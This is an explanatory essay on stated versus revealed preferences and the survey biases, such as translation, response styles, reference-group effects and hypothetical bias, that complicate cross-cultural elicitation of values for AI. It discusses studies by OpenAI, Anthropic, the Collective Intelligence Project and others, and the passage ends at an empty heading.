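# Stated and Revealed Preferences in Cross-Cultural Value Elicitation for AI

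## What stated and revealed preferences are

Stated preferences are what people say they want in a survey, an interview or a hypothetical choice. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers that people want, based on choices that have consequences for them. Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value, and it can produce both kinds of evidence. Companies and public bodies that want to know how artificial intelligence (AI) should behave use both, often across many countries at once, and the two frequently conflict.

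In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations by default, though users can turn the memory off in the settings. A polling firm asks users in two countries whether an assistant should remember their conversations, and 70 percent in country A and 60 percent in country B say it should not. Yet the company's records show that 85 percent of the same users in A and 90 percent in B have left the memory on. At least 55 percent of the users in A and at least 50 percent in B therefore object to the memory but keep it on. Researchers have reported similar gaps between what people say and do about personal data often enough to give them a name, the privacy paradox.

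A product manager could cite the records as proof that people like the feature, and a campaigner could cite the poll as proof that they do not. Each would rely on an assumption about what a preference is.

### Preferences and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. "I would rather repeat myself than have the assistant keep a record" states a preference in this sense, but "I care about privacy" does not, because it names no alternative. The question in the invented poll was only whether an assistant should remember, so respondents had to supply the alternative themselves, and their alternatives may have differed.

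Someone choosing between goods may also be ranking the results she can get from them. In the encyclopedia's example, whether she prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter. Similarly, a user who leaves the memory on may want to avoid explaining her job again every morning, without liking the record that makes this possible.

Theorists usually assume that preferences are complete (for any two options, the person ranks one higher or holds them equal) and transitive (someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). Completeness is a strong assumption about a new technology. A user who has never thought about AI memory, for example, may have no ranking to state in a poll or reveal by choosing a setting. If she had more information or thought longer, some gaps in her ranking would close in only one way, while others could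 close in several. Some may never close, because she cannot weigh the options' different advantages against each other.

A value is more general than a preference. It is a standard, such as privacy, honesty or loyalty to family, that a person applies to many choices. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values is widely used in survey research, treats values as beliefs closely tied to emotion that inform how people choose their actions. The same value can support opposite preferences in different settings. For example, someone who values privacy may want an AI assistant's memory turned off on a shared computer but not mind it on her own phone.

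AI researchers rarely distinguish preferences from values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. They found that 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, and that 82 percent substituted preferences for them. Both figures are rough. Pairs of readers agreed about 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is not far above chance after correcting for chance agreement (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also started from papers citing four well-known works that train models on human preferences, which biases it towards preferences. Still, the substitution is common enough to matter, because researchers who make it treat a record of which answer people picked as a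 record of what they value.

### Samuelson's idea and Sen's objection

Early economists explained choices by the pleasure, or utility, that people expected from them, but nobody could measure it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference through choice, with no reference to mental states. If a shopper takes X when she could have had Y, her choice reveals that she prefers X. This approach needs a consistency rule, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y over X on another occasion.

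*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what became of the proposal. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger version of the rule has the same implications for consumer demand as the utility theory it was meant to replace. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of observed choices. The programme ended up supplying the tools for estimating utility and preference from data, although it had set out to remove both from economics.

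In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the best-known objection, questioning the inference from what people choose to what they prefer. According to the summary of this lecture in *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006), satisfying the preference that a choice reveals need not leave the person better off. Sen also questioned the word "reveal", which presupposes something inside the person for behaviour to express. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* points out that, if there is such a thing, whether behaviour expresses it or serves some hidden purpose is an open empirical question.

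People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Beck credits this argument to the philosophers Alexander Rosenberg and Daniel Hausman, and illustrates it with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado cream. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about what he will eat. Similarly, a user might leave the assistant's memory on because she does not know it exists, or because she thinks that switching it off will delete her account. We can infer little about what she wants from her setting until we know what she believed.

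Duty and manners can also make people's choices differ from their preferences. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, retells Sen's example of a guest who declines the last apple on the table but takes one when there are several. Her two choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, but they make sense for someone who wants an apple and does not want to look greedy. Sen uses the word "commitment" for considerations people act on because they think they ought to, even when doing so reduces their own welfare. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, later generalized from such cases, arguing that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

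Pressure from other people can also include the threat of harm. Someone who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a new government. *Private and Public Preferences* observes that he may only think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines.

A person who habitually clicks through set-up screens without reading them leaves the memory on, and the company's records show the same choice for her as for a person who thought about it for an hour.

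Some economists accept all of this and reply that they never needed a mental notion of preference. On their view, saying that someone prefers X means only that she would choose X in certain circumstances. Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, quotes two of them, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, concludes that contemporary versions of the theory partly escape Sen's critique, but that it still holds outside consumer choice and markets.

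A company that wants to forecast how many users will keep an assistant's memory on next year can rely on past choices and ignore the reasons for them. If it wants to know whether people would approve of an assistant that remembers them, it also has to consider the beliefs, duties and habits behind those choices. Most questions about how AI should behave are of this second kind, so a revealed preference is best understood here as a fallible inference about what someone wants.

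### A scale of consequences

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a survey answer can be understood either as an introspective report from the one person with direct access to her own mind or as another piece of behaviour. On the behavioural reading, ticking a box is also a choice, but one with almost no consequences for the respondent. Saying and choosing therefore differ partly in degree, and the common methods can be ordered by how much the outcome matters to the person.

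| Kind of evidence | Example from the memory case | Consequences for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude question | "Should an assistant remember your conversations?" | None |
| Hypothetical choice | Picking between two imagined assistants, where the one that remembers costs less | None, though the trade-off is explicit |
| Ranking of AI answers | Ordering two replies, one of which uses a remembered detail | Usually none |
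| Paid choice | Giving up part of a study payment to have the memory off for a month | Small but real |
| Everyday behaviour | Leaving the switch alone or turning it off | The full consequences, noticed or not |

The table's rows are ordered by stakes, not accuracy. Higher stakes give people more reason to answer sincerely, but they do not correct false beliefs. A researcher who moves down the table also usually gives up control over what people knew, what pressure they were under and which options they had.

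Rankings of AI answers matter particularly because developers use them to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick, and then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but still use the comparisons to train the AI.

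Researchers disagree about whether to call this evidence stated or revealed preference. Smart and colleagues trace the method to revealed preference theory, since it infers what people value from what they pick. But they also quote Long Ouyang and colleagues, who trained an early OpenAI model this way and wrote that it followed "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly hired raters and the researchers themselves. Each label is partly right. A rater reads two actual texts and chooses between them, which is more than a respondent does when asked about AI in general. But the rater did not need the answer, will not act on it, even if it contains bad medical advice, and is usually paid the same whichever one they choose. The revealed label fits better when an ordinary user picks between two answers to her own question, because she then has to work with the one she chose.

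### Three questions that run together

The invented figures invite at least three questions, and arguments about AI and public values often slide from one to another.

What do people in these countries want? Both the poll and the settings bear on this, and either may mislead.

In the poll, 70 percent of respondents objected in A and 60 percent in B. A survey can measure the difference between two countries correctly but get both levels wrong, or get one country's level right but the difference wrong. Suppose the wording of the question added 20 points to objections in both countries. The true figures would be 50 and 40 percent, and the ten-point difference would still be correct. Now suppose instead that the question worked well in A, but a milder translation in B lowered objections there by ten points. The figure for A would be correct, but the difference between the countries would come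 entirely from the translation. Evidence that a survey describes one population well therefore does not guarantee that it compares two populations fairly.

Even perfect answers to the other questions would not settle what the assistant should do. The company could turn memory off by default in both countries, set a different default in each, or make every new user decide. Each policy serves something different, and people's choices cannot simply be treated as a guide to their welfare, because people also choose out of concern for others, a sense of justice or loyalty to a tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be tied tightly to both choice and welfare. Which preferences should have authority when they conflict is a matter of ethics and politics as much as measurement.

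### Country and culture

Studies described as cross-cultural mostly compare countries, because polling firms draw samples, governments make laws, and companies release products by country. A culture, in the sense of the meanings, norms and practices that people learn from those around them, seldom follows national borders. Punjabi speakers live in both India and Pakistan, and each country has many other languages and several religions, so an average for India may not describe any particular person there. People within a country also differ by age, schooling and whether they live in a city, and an online survey may reach only some of them.

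Countries also differ in ways that have little to do with culture, such as their privacy laws, prices and versions of the same software. If the memory switch is two menus deeper in the assistant sold in B than in the one sold in A, more people in B will leave memory on. A researcher who attributes this to a national indifference to privacy will have mistaken an effect of the menu design for a difference in values.

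Work on alignment often does not reach this difficulty. In 91 percent of the papers that Smart and colleagues read, the researchers named no particular group whose values the AI should follow. One team in the sample in effect chose a country by training a model on a collection of Chinese laws and texts on morality. Such a collection is evidence of what a state requires and what its moral writers recommend. To learn whether people in Chengdu or Harbin would give the same answers, the researchers would have to ask them or watch them choose.

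## How AI projects collect values across countries

Several AI projects now ask people in dozens of countries about their values. The projects differ in whom they ask, what they ask people to do, and what they do with the answers, so similar percentages from two projects may measure different things.

### Ranking answers to set prompts

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out rules for how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and compared their views with those rules. About a third lived in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

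In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and ranked four possible answers to each. They also explained their rankings and rated several criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). The paper released these criteria as a dataset. The synthetic prompts covered twelve principles in the Model Spec on which people might reasonably differ, from "Be empathetic" to the rule against erotica and gore, but participants never commented on the principles themselves. A model wrote the answers after listing different views of what an ideal reply would be.

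Each participant could rank only four machine-written responses. If she wanted the assistant to ask a question back, and none of the four included one, her ranking would not show that preference, though her written comments might.

To compare the rankings with the rules, OpenAI gave the Model Spec to one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers accordingly. On average, people agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

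The 80 percent figure is easy to overinterpret. If it is the share of answer pairs that a person and the model ranked in the same order, two random rankings would score 50 percent on average. OpenAI also notes that the model had been trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules. The figure also depends on which prompts OpenAI selected, and more prompts about erotica would probably have lowered it.

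OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether people's comments supported them. For example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated procedure missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether they agreed with the proposals.

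OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They accepted a clarification about political content. The new wording, as quoted by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, lets the model write such content for "an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of politician or party, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Many participants also favoured political content tailored to particular audiences, but the reviewers rejected this because it risked large-scale targeting of individuals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, and that OpenAI postponed that change pending more research and product development.

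OpenAI acknowledges as a limitation that participants judged each difference in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Someone who ranked an erotic story first had not necessarily considered how to keep such stories from children, or whether users might become emotionally dependent on them. The ranking is fair evidence of which reply that person liked, but weak evidence of which rule they would choose for all users. This gives OpenAI a reason not to follow the majority automatically, but the same weakness affects the rankings it counted as agreement with its rules.

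The study also reveals little about differences between countries. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared, and left their disagreements for future research.

### Interviews with users

Anthropic let people answer in their own words. During one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by its AI assistant, Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. According to *Compacting*, an essay on the study's methods, 112,846 people took part, but Anthropic excluded about 32,000 of them because their interviews were "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal".

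The interviewer asked people what they had last used AI for, what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how AI's development might go against their values. *What do you want from AI?* reports that 97.6 percent gave a substantive answer to the magic-wand question and 88.1 percent to the last question, about concerns.

Claude also asked follow-up questions, which changed what Anthropic recorded. Some people first said they wanted to automate their email. When Claude asked what this would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families. The transcripts cannot show whether the follow-up uncovered a goal they already had or led them to think of a more admirable one.

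Anthropic then used Claude to classify the interviews. Its researchers derived the categories from clusters of similar answers and validated the classifiers by hand. Claude assigned each person one main hope but could assign several concerns. The most common hope was professional excellence (18.8 percent), followed by personal transformation (13.7 percent) and help with managing life (13.5 percent). The most common concern was unreliable AI (26.7 percent), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3 percent).

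Respondents did not choose from a list, so these percentages reflect only the topics they brought up themselves. About 13 percent raised surveillance or privacy, but others may have cared about these issues and talked about their jobs instead. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a follow-up analysis of the same interviews, acknowledges this problem and recommends confirming its findings with structured surveys.

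Anthropic reports several differences between regions:

- Overall, 67 percent of respondents were positive about AI, and no country fell below 60 percent. Negative sentiment ranged from 24 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa to 36 percent in Western Europe.
- In Sub-Saharan Africa 18 percent voiced no concern at all, compared with 8 percent in North America.
- Learning was the main hope of 14 percent in Central Asia and 13 percent in South Asia, against 8 percent worldwide. Respondents in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia more often hoped to start or build a business, while those in North America and Oceania more often wanted help managing their lives.
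- In East Asia, 7 percent mentioned surveillance and 12 percent mentioned governance, the lowest shares of any region. The worldwide figures were 13 and 15 percent.

Anthropic concludes that the West worries about who owns and controls AI, while East Asia worries more about what using it does to a person. The figures support the first part better than the second. Surveillance was mentioned in East Asia at about half the worldwide rate, but concern about losing the ability to think for oneself was only slightly more common there than worldwide (18 against 16 percent), as was concern about losing meaning (13 against 12 percent).

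The differences also need not be cultural. Anthropic suggests that users in poorer countries may be unusually enthusiastic early adopters, and that losing a job to AI feels remote where few workplaces use it. The company does not offer Claude in mainland China, so its roughly 10,000 East Asian respondents probably include few people living there. Nearly half of all respondents came from North America or Western Europe, while about 2,000 came from Sub-Saharan Africa. The classifier may also work better in some languages than in others. If it recognised mild worry more often in English than in Korean, Koreans would appear less worried, and researchers checking its results by hand would miss this unless they compared accuracy across languages.

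All the respondents were volunteers who already used Claude, and they described their hopes before their concerns, which may have made the results more positive. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* also notes that the interviewer was a product of the company running the study. Users might hold back criticism when talking to it, or be more candid than with a human stranger.

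Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but unlike OpenAI, it does not identify a rule it changed as a result. It has used the results mainly to choose further research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time. For interviews completed after March 23, 2026, Anthropic may also combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Researchers could then compare what groups of users say with what they do.

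Anyone comparing what people say they value in AI with how they use it would have to choose the measures carefully. *What do you want from AI?* cites an earlier Anthropic analysis in which only 2.9 percent of Claude conversations were about emotional matters. In the interviews, 16 percent of people described emotional support as a benefit of AI. These figures do not conflict, because the first is a share of conversations and the second is a share of people. A user can have a hundred conversations about spreadsheets and still care most about a single one that gave her emotional support.

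### Repeated surveys of the public

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, surveys people beyond any one company's customers. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* summarises seven survey rounds involving more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. In each round, roughly 1,000 people go online to answer questions on a topic such as work or companionship and explain their views.

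The results cover both opinions and habits. Fifty-five percent of respondents trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34 percent trusted the companies that make them. About 67 percent used AI for emotional support at least monthly. Most feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI (87.4 percent), yet parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions (54.5 against 42.2 percent). The index calls this a "Parent Paradox", but it does not clearly show that parents act against their stated views. They may want different rules for themselves and their children, and their use of companions was self-reported rather than recorded.

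The project's respondents must be much keener users of AI than the general public, although the project describes them as "a representative sample of the globe". If two-thirds of the world's adults used AI for emotional support every month, that would be well over three billion people, whereas *What do you want from AI?* observes that most people in most countries have never used generative AI.

The rounds are also too small for most comparisons between countries. A round of 1,000 people spread evenly over 70 countries has about 14 per country. Even if those 14 were a random sample, a result of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Researchers can compare larger regions or combine rounds that repeat the same question, but they can learn little from a single round about how, for example, Kenya and Chile differ.

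The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Weval, a platform for turning public expectations into tests of AI systems. A test's writer supplies prompts and lists what a good answer should and should not do, and the platform scores models against the list. In the index, 73.1 percent of respondents supported discouraging children's attachment to AI. A test could include a message from a lonely ten-year-old and require the model not to present itself as her best friend. The survey result supports this aim, but the test's writer still has to decide whether a warm reply counts as encouraging attachment.

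### Older surveys as a yardstick for models

Before companies began running such studies, researchers could compare AI models with existing surveys. The best known is the World Values Survey, which an international network of social scientists began in 1981 and has repeated in waves since. Each national team usually interviews at least 1,200 adults, mostly face to face and in local languages, about subjects including religion, family, work and politics. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs similar cross-national surveys on public affairs.

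In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built a test called GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions in these two sources. They recorded the probability that a language model assigned to each answer and compared it with the percentage of people in each country who had chosen that answer. Their similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so identical distributions score 1.

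By default, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told it to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved towards that country's, although some seemed to rely on stereotypes. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of people who speak those languages.

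A high score shows that a model reproduces a country's answers, but people there may not want an assistant that does so. Someone who tells an interviewer that she thinks divorce is never justifiable may still want an assistant to explain divorce law to her sister without passing judgement.

### Rating answers in live conversations

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected survey answers and ratings of AI replies from the same people. Their dataset, PRISM, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, including samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

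Participants wrote their own prompts, some on any subject they liked and others about values or controversial issues. Up to four unnamed models replied to the opening message. Participants rated each reply on a sliding scale, and the conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. Their ratings therefore had a small consequence, unlike the rankings in OpenAI's study. Researchers can also check whether participants who said in the survey that they valued factual accuracy later gave accurate replies higher ratings.

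Countries are harder to compare when participants choose their own topics. If participants in one country asked mostly about abortion and those in another mostly about recipes, their ratings could differ even if both groups would have judged the same replies identically. Fixed prompts avoid this problem, but then the researchers choose the topics. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced a later dataset of 233,319 comparisons of AI answers, made by people in five countries.

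### Language and missing people

Researchers cannot assume that a question means the same thing everywhere. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reviewed public surveys about AI and found that their designs were vulnerable to Western assumptions, including in how they presented ethical concepts. OpenAI and the PRISM team worked in English, which avoided translation but excluded most people in countries such as Japan and Mexico. Even in English, a reader in Nairobi and another in Texas may have different ideas of what makes an answer "neutral".

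| Design | Between saying and choosing | Who is missing | Does it test for equal meaning across languages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rankings | In between: people order actual answers, but nothing depends on the result | People who do not read English; residents of all but 19 countries | No; the prompts are in English |
| Anthropic's interviews | Saying, in people's own words | People who do not use Claude or cannot get it | The main report describes no such test |
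| Global Dialogues, by the Collective Intelligence Project | Saying, including what people report about their own habits | People who are offline and, probably, many who do not use AI | The index describes no such test |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Saying, mostly about subjects other than AI | Residents of countries that the original surveys left out | No, though other researchers have tested some World Values Survey scales |
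| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | Both: a survey, then ratings that decide which model continues the conversation | People who cannot converse in English | No; the study is in English |

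## How a stated answer is produced and where it goes wrong

Most of the evidence that AI projects collect across countries is answers to questions. Survey researchers often analyse an answer with a model associated with the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, in which a respondent understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement and fits it to the options on offer. Each step can introduce an error.

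### One answer in four steps

Suppose a pollster asks a nurse, "How comfortable are you with an AI assistant remembering your conversations?" and offers a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

The nurse first has to work out what the question means. The pollster is asking about a record that lasts from one conversation to the next. If she thinks the question is about the assistant keeping track of what she typed a minute ago, which she could hardly do without, she will answer a different question.

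Even if she understands the question, the experiences she recalls may not be representative. She has used the assistant hundreds of times, but she thinks of the evening when it mentioned her divorce while her sister was reading over her shoulder.

She then has to weigh that evening against the time she saves by not explaining her job again. If she has never compared the two before, she forms her opinion on the spot, and small things can change it, such as the wording of the question or an earlier question about data leaks.

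Finally, she has to turn mild unease into a number. Nobody has told her whether mild unease is a 2, a 3 or a 4, and she may choose a higher number if the interviewer seems keen on technology.

Averaging the answers of 1,000 people largely cancels out errors that vary randomly from person to person, but not errors that most respondents share. Shared errors distort a comparison between two countries when they are larger in one than in the other.

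### Errors that differ between countries

Translating a question can change its meaning. For example, a translator has to decide whether an AI assistant "remembers" conversations or "stores" them, and the second verb may sound more worrying. The usual safeguard is back-translation, in which someone translates the new version back into the original language so that researchers can compare it with the original. This catches plain mistakes, but a word with different connotations can still translate back to the original word.

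People also tend to give answers that make them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias. What looks good depends on the country and on who is asking. A student may play down her use of AI where teachers see it as cheating and exaggerate it where employers see it as a skill. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, add that people in some cultures may be more likely to give modest answers that hide their real opinion of themselves.

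Response styles are habits of answering that don't depend on a question's content. One is agreeing with any statement. Suppose 40 percent of people in a country want AI assistants to remember conversations and 60 percent want them to forget, but a fifth of each group agrees with any statement. Then 52 percent will agree that assistants should remember (the 40 percent who want this, plus a fifth of the other 60). If a second country has the same views but no habit of agreeing, its figure will be 40 percent, and a careless analyst will report a 12-point difference in values. Asking about the opposite statement exposes the problem, because 68 percent of people in the first country will agree that assistants should forget, and the two figures add up to 120 percent.

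Other response styles are habits of using certain parts of the scale. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, analysed the answers of more than 5,000 high-school students to 57 questions with seven-point scales. Students in Sendai and Taipei chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States, and the Americans chose the extremes most often. Students with equally strong opinions might therefore answer 7 in Minneapolis and 5 in Sendai. A report on the share of people who "strongly agree" would be especially misleading. Researchers can rescale answers to remove these habits, but if people in one country really feel more strongly about most things, rescaling will remove that difference too.

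### The reference-group effect

A question such as "Are you careful with your personal data?" does not specify a comparison group. Heine and colleagues argue that people usually compare themselves with those around them, and call the resulting distortion the reference-group effect. In their example, a man of 5 feet 9 inches feels a little tall where the average is 5 feet 8, and a man of 5 feet 11 feels a little short where the average is 6 feet, so the shorter man will rate his own height higher.

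The same can happen to national averages. Suppose we measure carefulness by counting how many of ten common apps a person blocks from seeing her location. A survey asks people in two countries to rate their own carefulness from 1 to 7, where 4 means average. Each person starts at 4 and adds a point for every app she blocks above her country's average, or subtracts a point for every app below it.

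| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Apps refused, national average | 6 | 3 |
| Apps refused, average among people surveyed | 5 | 4 |
| Average self-rating | 4 + (5 − 6) = 3 | 4 + (4 − 3) = 5 |

The people surveyed in A refuse more apps but rate themselves as less careful. The reversal happens because they are less careful than their compatriots, while those surveyed in B are more careful than theirs. This could easily happen in a survey of AI users, who may be unusual in different ways in different countries. With representative samples, both average ratings would be 4, and the real difference of three apps would not appear in them.

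People probably also judge themselves by standards that do not depend on their compatriots. Suppose they give weight *w* to the national average and the rest to a standard that both countries share. The measured difference between A and B is then 1 − 3*w*. It equals the true difference of 1 when *w* is 0, is zero when *w* is one third, and has the wrong sign when *w* is larger.

Heine and colleagues tested the effect on the familiar claim in psychology that North Americans are more individualistic and East Asians more collectivistic. Of 76 published comparisons of the two regions on relevant scales, only 42 pointed in the expected direction, about as many as chance would produce. Yet 14 academic specialists on Japan, who had spent an average of 24 years there, leaned towards the expected answer on all 23 items of a standard questionnaire.

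To test whether the reference group was responsible, the researchers recruited 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. On the standard questionnaire, the two groups differed only weakly in the expected direction. When participants compared themselves explicitly with people from the other country, the Canadians scored as clearly more independent and the Japanese as more attached to their groups. When they compared themselves with their own compatriots, the Canadians scored higher than the Japanese on attachment to their groups.

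Participants might have been repeating stereotypes about the other country, so a further study avoided mentioning any group. It pooled responses to standard questionnaires from about 1,700 people, mostly students, in Canada and Japan. Canadians of European and Asian descent, who presumably compare themselves with similar groups of people, differed slightly in the expected direction. The expected pattern disappeared between the two countries, as Canadians scored higher on both independence and attachment to groups. This result is the hardest to explain without a reference-group effect, although Asian-Canadians are not a sample of people in Japan.

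Critics of the familiar claim, including the psychologists Takano, Osaka and Matsumoto, explain the missing differences more simply. They argue that the surveys are right and the stereotype is wrong or out of date. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* challenges the effect itself, using three large international datasets in which people in richer countries consistently rated their social and economic status higher. If people judged their status only against their neighbours, average ratings would be unrelated to national wealth, so *w* in the formula seems to be well below 1 for wealth. It could still be large for traits such as independence or carefulness, because it is easier to learn that another country is richer than to learn how careful its people are.

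Researchers can reduce the risk by asking about something concrete. "At least twice a day" means the same thing in Osaka and Toronto, but "often" may not. For the same reason, it would be better to compare A and B by a count of refused apps than by a self-rating.

### Overstating what one would pay or do

Respondents who understand a question and answer it sincerely may still predict their own behaviour badly. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice is real. Interest in it grew after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to put a price on damage to Alaska's coast and wildlife.

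To measure the bias, researchers compare hypothetical answers with answers from a procedure that gives participants a reason to be honest. In one, a participant states the most she would pay for a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the mug at that price. If she overstates, she could have to pay more than the mug is worth to her, and if she understates, she could miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to her.

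The size of the bias depends on what people are valuing and how researchers ask. In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three. Penn and Hu's *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) covered 131 studies, with an average overstatement of almost twofold, according to Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* found a factor of two across 87 studies.

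The bias is much smaller for ordinary consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, put it at 21 percent across 77 studies and found it was larger for more expensive products. They note that earlier meta-analyses, including List and Gallet's, concentrated on public goods, such as a clean coastline, which people rarely buy. Paying for an AI assistant resembles an ordinary purchase, while paying for AI that is safer for everyone is more like paying for a public good.

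Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring a price from people's choices between products overstated what they would pay by about 10 percentage points more than asking them directly did. Many marketing researchers expect the opposite, that people answer more accurately when they choose between whole products than when they name a price.

Several remedies appear to work. According to Crane, telling respondents about the bias and asking them to avoid it (known as cheap talk) reduced the gap by 41 percent. Stressing that their answers matter reduced it by 95 percent, and asking how certain they were reduced it by 99 percent. The last figure may overstate how well the method works, because researchers often count uncertain "yes" answers as "no", which lowers the average whether or not those respondents would really have paid. Cheap talk also has an uneven record. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025),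 in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined twelve articles that tested it and published the wording. Only three found that it clearly worked, and four had mixed results.

Hypothetical bias can also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose people in country A say they would pay $10 a month for a private assistant and people in country B say $6. If both overstate by a factor of two, people in A would really pay $5 and people in B $3, so A's figure is still higher. But if people in A overstate by a factor of two and people in B by only 1.2, both would really pay $5. We cannot determine which case is true from the average bias in a meta-analysis.

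A survey that is accurate on average can still mismeasure the effect of new information. Suppose people say they would pay $5 for privacy and do pay $5. After reading about a data breach, they say $8 but still pay $5. The survey was accurate before the news, but researchers relying on it would wrongly conclude that the news changed behaviour. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) makes this argument formally and concludes that researchers interested in such effects should keep using real stakes.

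### What workers say they do with AI

Some questions ask people to describe their behaviour rather than predict it. Before its interviews with 81,000 users, Anthropic (2025) tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdworking platforms. Sixty-five percent described AI's main role in their work as assistance, in which they and the AI work on a task together, and 35 percent described it as automation, in which the AI does the task itself. When Anthropic analysed actual use of Claude, it classified 47 percent of tasks as assistance and 49 percent as automation, and left the rest unclassified.

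Social desirability could explain some of the gap. In the general workforce sample, 69 percent of professionals mentioned a stigma around using AI at work, and one fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process." People in such workplaces have a reason to describe AI as a helper rather than a substitute. They may also remember their long exchanges with AI better than the many times they pasted in a document and copied out the result.

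But Anthropic lists other possible explanations that don't involve misreporting. The interviews and the usage data came from different samples. Professionals may use other companies' products for other tasks. They may also rework Claude's output after the conversation ends, so what looks like automation in the logs could be part of a collaboration.

As with the figures on emotional support, the interview figures are shares of people, while the log figures are shares of conversations. Suppose 65 people use AI only for assistance and have ten conversations each, while 35 use it only for automation and have twenty each. Assistance then accounts for 650 of 1,350 conversations, or 48 percent, even though 65 percent of the people accurately described their use as assistance.

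To show that people misdescribe how they use AI, Anthropic would have to compare each person's answer with records of that person's AI use. Even then, the comparison would directly measure only errors about behaviour, not errors about preference. Someone who automates most of her work because of a deadline may still prefer to work with the AI step by step. The participants were also mainly Western workers, so the study cannot show whether the gap between described and actual use varies across cultures.

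### Questions that predict what people do

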